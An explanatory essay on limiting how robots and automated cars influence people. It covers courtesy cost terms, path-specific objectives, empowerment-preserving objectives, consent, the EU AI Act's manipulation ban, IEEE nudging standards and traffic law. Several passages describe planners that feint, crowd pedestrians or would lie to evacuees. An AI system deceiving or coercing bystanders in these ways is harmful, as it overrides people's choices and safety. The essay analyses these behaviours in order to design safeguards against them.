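Robots that talk combine both kinds of influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani et al., 2026) reviews evidence that a physical body can make a machine more persuasive. In healthcare, people followed instructions from robots more than from tablets, but other experiments found no difference in trust between a robot and either its virtual counterpart or a smart speaker. A hospital robot that says it is carrying blood gives people a reason to step aside, but it is also rolling toward them as it speaks, so if they move, it is hard to know whether they did so because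 of the reason or the approaching robot.

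## Building limits on influence into machines and rules

A hospital robot's planner gives a plan the same score whether people move because the robot asked them to or because it is rolling toward them. Designers can change what the planner rewards, and lawmakers can forbid some methods of influence.

### A penalty for leaving a driver worse off

The 2016 driving planner doesn't count other drivers' losses against the car. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, make them count. They write the car's objective as a cost to minimize:

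C_R = C_self + λ · max{0, C_H − C_ref}

C_self is the car's own cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_H is the driver's predicted cost if the car carries out its plan, and C_ref is the driver's cost in a reference case that the designer chooses. The weight λ sets how much courtesy counts. Because of the zero, the car's total cost rises if its plan leaves the driver worse off than in the reference case, but doesn't fall if the plan leaves them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with research showing that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

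In the earlier example with one number for each party, a car that moved u meters toward the next lane slowed the driver by 2u m/s. The driver's cost was 8u² and the car's own cost was u² − 2u. If the reference case is a car that stays in its lane, C_ref is zero and the car minimizes

u² − 2u + 8λu²

which gives u = 1/(1 + 8λ). Without courtesy, the car moves a full meter. A weight of 1 reduces the move to 11 cm, which still slows the driver by 0.22 m/s. No finite weight reduces it to zero, because the first few centimeters cost the driver almost nothing and gain the car something. A fleet with a courtesy term could still impose on a great many drivers, a little at a time.

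In simulation, the penalty changed the 2016 planner's maneuvers as expected. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged, until the driver no longer had to brake. When the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind the driver. At an intersection, a car without the penalty turned left at once and made the oncoming driver brake, while a courteous one waited for the driver to pass.

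Sun and colleagues also asked whether people drive as if they faced such a penalty. They fitted cost functions to 100 lane changes recorded by cameras on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and tested them on 53 others. Adding a courtesy term produced paths that were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This improvement on new data is decent evidence of courtesy, since an extra term is only guaranteed to help with the data used for fitting. But a larger gap also protects the merging driver from being hit from behind, so self-interest may explain some of the apparent courtesy.

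The courtesy weight λ that best fits human drivers isn't necessarily the right one for a car. Sun and colleagues note that cars perhaps shouldn't copy human drivers, and they suggest a higher weight for cars with no passengers. λ also means little without the other weights in the model. When the researchers added the courtesy term, the fitted weight on keeping to the speed limit fell from about 20,800 to 196. A regulator therefore couldn't simply require every manufacturer to use a courtesy weight of 2.

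The car in these simulations is courteous to only one person. In one scenario, an obstacle blocks its lane and it has to borrow the oncoming lane, where a human driver is approaching. With a high enough weight on courtesy, the car backs up to block the vehicle behind it and keep it out of the human driver's way. The blocked vehicle is a machine in the simulation, but on a real road it could have someone in it, and the car would be crowding them.

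### Worse off than what?

Sun and colleagues test several reference cases. These often give the same result, but they differ when a driver wants to turn right and an automated car is coming from the left and going straight.

| Reference case | What the driver would have done | What the courteous car does |
|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | Turned at once | Gives way |
| The car acts only to help the driver | Turned at once | Gives way |
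| The car carries on as before | Slowed down | Goes first |

The choice of reference case determines who goes first. A car that compares itself with a perfectly helpful car can never leave the driver better off than that car would, so the zero in the formula never applies. It then ranks its plans exactly as if it counted the driver's full cost, which Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid because it might make the car too timid.

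Using what the car was already doing as the reference has the opposite defect. Suppose the car in the numerical example is already half a meter toward the next lane, and the driver loses 2 points as a result. The driver would lose the same 2 points if the car carried on, so the car can stay there without a penalty. With a weight of 1 and an absent car as the reference, it would pull back to 11 cm. A delivery robot that has stopped in the middle of a sidewalk could likewise stay there without a penalty.

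The baseline for threats is what a person is entitled to expect, and none of these cases uses it. A designer could do so by setting C_ref to the cost the driver would incur if everyone observed the right of way. The car would then be penalized for taking someone else's turn but not for taking its own. The designer would still have to program who has the right of way, and New York drivers' views on that differ from the rules in their state's manual.

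Even with the right reference case, the penalty would miss most feints. A person in the corridor who steps 0.45 m aside for a feint moves no farther than one who does so for an honest signal, so the robot receives the same penalty for both. Frightening people is penalized only if the model of their preferences includes fear, and the model in these simulations covers speed, comfort, distance to other cars and progress toward a goal.

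### No credit for making people move

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive to influence people instead of putting a price on it. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it ought to be and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. The planner scores each action a as

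U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the usual reward and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have turned out under some default action ā. Whatever the action does to Z earns nothing.

In one example, an agent gets 10 points for reaching an ice-cream cone by a short path and 1 point for going the long way, because the ice cream melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will still be on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way.

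The corridor robot can use the same calculation, with the person's position as the delicate part and "they stay in the middle" as the default. The ordinary planner predicts that the person will make room if the robot drives at them or moves to one wall early. The path-specific planner assumes the person stays in the middle, so it predicts that either action would waste time and the robot would still end up in the doorway. The scores below are invented.

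| Robot's plan | Ordinary planner | Path-specific planner | Path-specific, plus 2 points for legible motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight at the person | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Move to one wall early | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Wait in the doorway | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ordinary planner crowds the person. The path-specific planner waits in the doorway without crowding, feinting or signaling. It doesn't signal by moving to the wall because that move is useful only because the person may respond to it, and a full ban on credit for people's responses covers honest signals as well as threats.

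The last column shows one way around this. The designer rewards the robot for motion that shows its true intention, whether or not anyone moves because of it. The robot then signals and is ready to wait. If the person steps aside, the robot sees them at the wall, replans and drives past. The robot can again influence the person by giving them a true belief, but the other kinds of influence are still blocked.

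The robot needs two models of how people respond. It should score its plans with an artificial model, in which people stay where they are, and use a realistic one for braking. If it used the artificial model for braking too, it would fail to anticipate a startled person stepping into its path.

Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent accidents or stop the machine from benefiting from them. Farquhar and colleagues gave their agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by mistake and then took the short path. They regard taking that path as sensible in many cases, since it is now clear. A robot that startles people by coming around corners too fast would likewise benefit each time, and nothing in its objective would make it slow down.

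A second experiment simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the change in their preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. But their preferences still shifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where unintended influence does little harm, and they know of no way to prove that in advance. Hallways seem unlikely to meet that condition, since people did most of the avoiding in Goyal and colleagues' experiment even though none of the programs relied on it.

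### Preserving people's power to reach their goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that a machine should protect what people are able to do, without guessing what they want. The machine considers many goals a person might have and estimates C_g, the chance that the person could reach goal g, reduced for any delay. With the exponent they favor, the person's power in bits is

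I = log₂ Σ C_g²

Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. Suppose a person in the corridor might want to stay put, enter a side room or walk to the far end. If nothing is in the way, they have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and if the robot permanently blocks the far end, they have 1 bit.

Crowding usually delays people without stopping them. If each second of delay reduces C_g by 1 percent, a 5-second wait for the far end lowers the person's power only to 1.54 bits. A wheelchair user who loses 50 seconds reversing to a curb ramp and coming back is left with 1.24 bits. Brief obstruction therefore has little effect on the measure compared with serious obstruction, unless the designer makes the discount steeper.

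When the machine adds up several people's power, it gives the most weight to those with the least. At one setting of the formula, no gain to a person who starts with 1 bit of power can make up for another person's fall from 1 bit to none. Under that setting, a robot couldn't justify trapping a wheelchair user by saving time for one equally constrained pedestrian.

Heitzig and Potham derive several predictions about such a machine's behavior. It would make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The corridor robot would commit to waiting for anyone who stays in the middle, and a bluff would be impossible. The proof covers a single, perfectly rational person and a machine that always picks its best option. The machine would also ask people to confirm an order, since they sometimes give one by mistake. If they err 10 percent of the time and delays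 matter little, it would ask for one confirmation and then obey.

Heitzig and Potham expect, based on an informal argument, that the machine will improve communication with people and give them useful information. But they concede that it might give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would leave everybody worse off. Suppose people leaving a smoky building will rush the door if they think others are about to. A robot that tells each of them that everyone else is queuing calmly may get more of them out, so the objective would favor that lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behavior and what the machine predicts.

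Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and includes no trials with people. Under their objective, a hospital robot would be rewarded for deliveries only insofar as they help people reach their goals. An operator might prefer a variant they mention, in which the machine pursues another objective but must not let people's power fall below its starting level. They warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy, as it could be in a corridor 1.8 m wide, where almost anything the robot does gets in somebody's way.

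### People who never agreed

An influence that would otherwise be wrong can be acceptable if the person consents to it. *Knowledge Isn't Power*, which is based mainly on Canadian law, asks whether people can give informed consent to social robots. They would need to understand what the robot can do and remain free to act on that understanding. Telling them the facts may not ensure either. In one experiment the paper describes, participants doing a dull task knew they could leave at any time. When they tried to leave, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half did.

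The paper rejects "buyer beware" labels. It advises designers to be open about a robot's pretenses and to limit them to matters that have little effect on whether a person decides to deal with the robot. It also questions agreements that people have little choice but to accept, such as a contract for a robot that a parent believes their autistic child needs.

These measures concern users, but bystanders haven't agreed to anything. A robotaxi passenger can choose a more assertive setting and accept rougher braking, but can't consent for the cyclist in the next lane. An approaching robot also has little time to explain its behavior to bystanders. A notice at the hospital entrance wouldn't help much, because a patient who needs treatment can't just leave. Andriella and colleagues suggest that a robot's physical presence may also make its influence harder to overlook or escape. A person can close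 a chatbot's window but may have to leave the sidewalk to avoid a robot.

Tort law is a better model for bystanders because it covers harm between people whether or not they have a contract. *Knowledge Isn't Power* compares robot makers with bars, which owe their customers a duty of care because they profit from a risk they create. An operator who profits from putting robots on a sidewalk also creates a risk for pedestrians, and the case for a duty of care is at least as strong because pedestrians, unlike a bar's customers, get no service in return.

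Bystanders can still consent on the spot. If a robot stops, asks to pass and waits, a person who waves it through has agreed to that one encounter, as long as the robot would have accepted a refusal.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques," as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies when the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret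 the ban, though Wiggin, another law firm, notes that they aren't binding.

A robot's feint in the corridor is a deceptive technique and changes where the pedestrian steps, but losing a second or two is hardly significant harm. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation would apply more readily if feints were likely to send people into the path of a forklift. The operator couldn't then avoid the ban by saying that the robot had learned to feint by itself, because the ban doesn't require an intention to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

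The ban is harder to apply to crowding. The same analysis describes the ban as aimed at influence that people don't notice, but people do notice a robot driving at them, and the only thing hidden from them is that it would brake. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. That ban fits a fleet that has learned to crowd elderly pedestrians because they give way, but it too requires significant harm.

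The threshold also allows influence that benefits people. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives subliminal techniques that encourage people to quit smoking as an example of influence unlikely to cause significant harm. The warehouse feint that saves a worker would be lawful for the same reason. This law doesn't help people who object to manipulation for undermining their autonomy, even when it benefits them. The ban suits chatbots better, since a user falsely told that a flight is booked can lose a lot of money.

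Self-driving cars may be outside Article 5's ban. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in the products listed in Section B of its first annex, which include motor vehicles. Article 5 isn't one of them, according to the current text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Read literally, this leaves a car's driving system to vehicle law if the system counts as high-risk.

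A stricter rule could be modeled on a recent addition to Article 5. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban includes systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A similar rule for moving machines would apply to a planner that predictably crowds people, even if its designer only asked for punctual deliveries. No one would have to prove serious harm in each encounter.

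### Standards for robots that nudge

IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (P7008) is the rule closest to this subject. IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, authorized the project in June 2017 and still lists it as a draft. P7008 isn't among the new standards IEEE (2026) approved between June and September 2026, although the same list includes a new project on safety and trust between robots and people in homes and schools.

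The group behind P7008 starts from what IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted* calls "the human dignity of informed, non-coerced choice." *Nudging Robot Engineers* (Sullins, 2021) gives one of the group's test cases, robots that tried to enforce social distancing and mask wearing during the COVID pandemic. Such a robot has to enforce a distance rule between people, and can satisfy it only by getting them to move.

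An older IEEE description of its standard on nudging defines nudges as overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations that influence "a user," which would exclude most people a delivery robot meets. The current description drops that limit but covers systems that influence behavior "by subtle means." The standard could therefore apply to a feint but not to crowding, since driving straight at someone isn't subtle. Even where it applies, it only prescribes a design process and requires organizations to produce evidence that they took steps against harm. A company could follow the process, document the feint and keep using it, unless a law or a customer's contract required more.

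Another draft, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, was open for public comment until September 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It covers a subcategory of digital nudges, so it seems to be more about influence on screens than on sidewalks.

### Rules of the road

Limits on how drivers influence one another have been in traffic law for much longer. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, a driver who must give way may not go ahead if this might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. The rule depends on the effect on other drivers, so a court doesn't need to know what a planner intended or whether it can intend anything.

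This rule would prohibit the worst crowding. A car changing lanes has to give way to traffic already in the lane, so it breaks the rule if it cuts in and makes a driver brake hard, but not if it makes the driver ease off slightly. The word "abruptly" serves much the same purpose as the weight λ in the courtesy term, except that lawmakers chose it publicly and it applies to every car. It also has the same weakness, since a fleet can still delay any number of people gently.

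The convention also bars drivers from holding others up by driving abnormally slowly without good reason. That rule could apply to Lazar and colleagues' automated cars, which slow down until the driver behind changes lanes. The operator would have to persuade a court that increasing road capacity for everyone is a good reason.

Traffic law largely fails to cover the slowing nudge, because a driver turning left has to yield to the oncoming car. If the driver trusts the slowdown and the car hits them as it speeds up again, the law will usually blame the driver for failing to yield, even though the car's operator influenced the decision to turn. An investigator would need the car's planning records to discover that it had slowed down to get the driver to turn.

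A feint, such as drifting to one side of the lane as if about to turn, may not break any traffic rule. A false turn signal breaks the rules on signaling, but drifting isn't a signal in the legal sense. Only the general duty not to endanger or obstruct others would apply, and a feint that works smoothly may not violate it.

Each city decides its own rules for sidewalks, and traffic law doesn't apply in a hospital corridor. But the hospital can set its own terms in the contract with the robot's supplier. It could require the robot to use the doorway unless the person has already begun to make room, and to record how far each of them moved.
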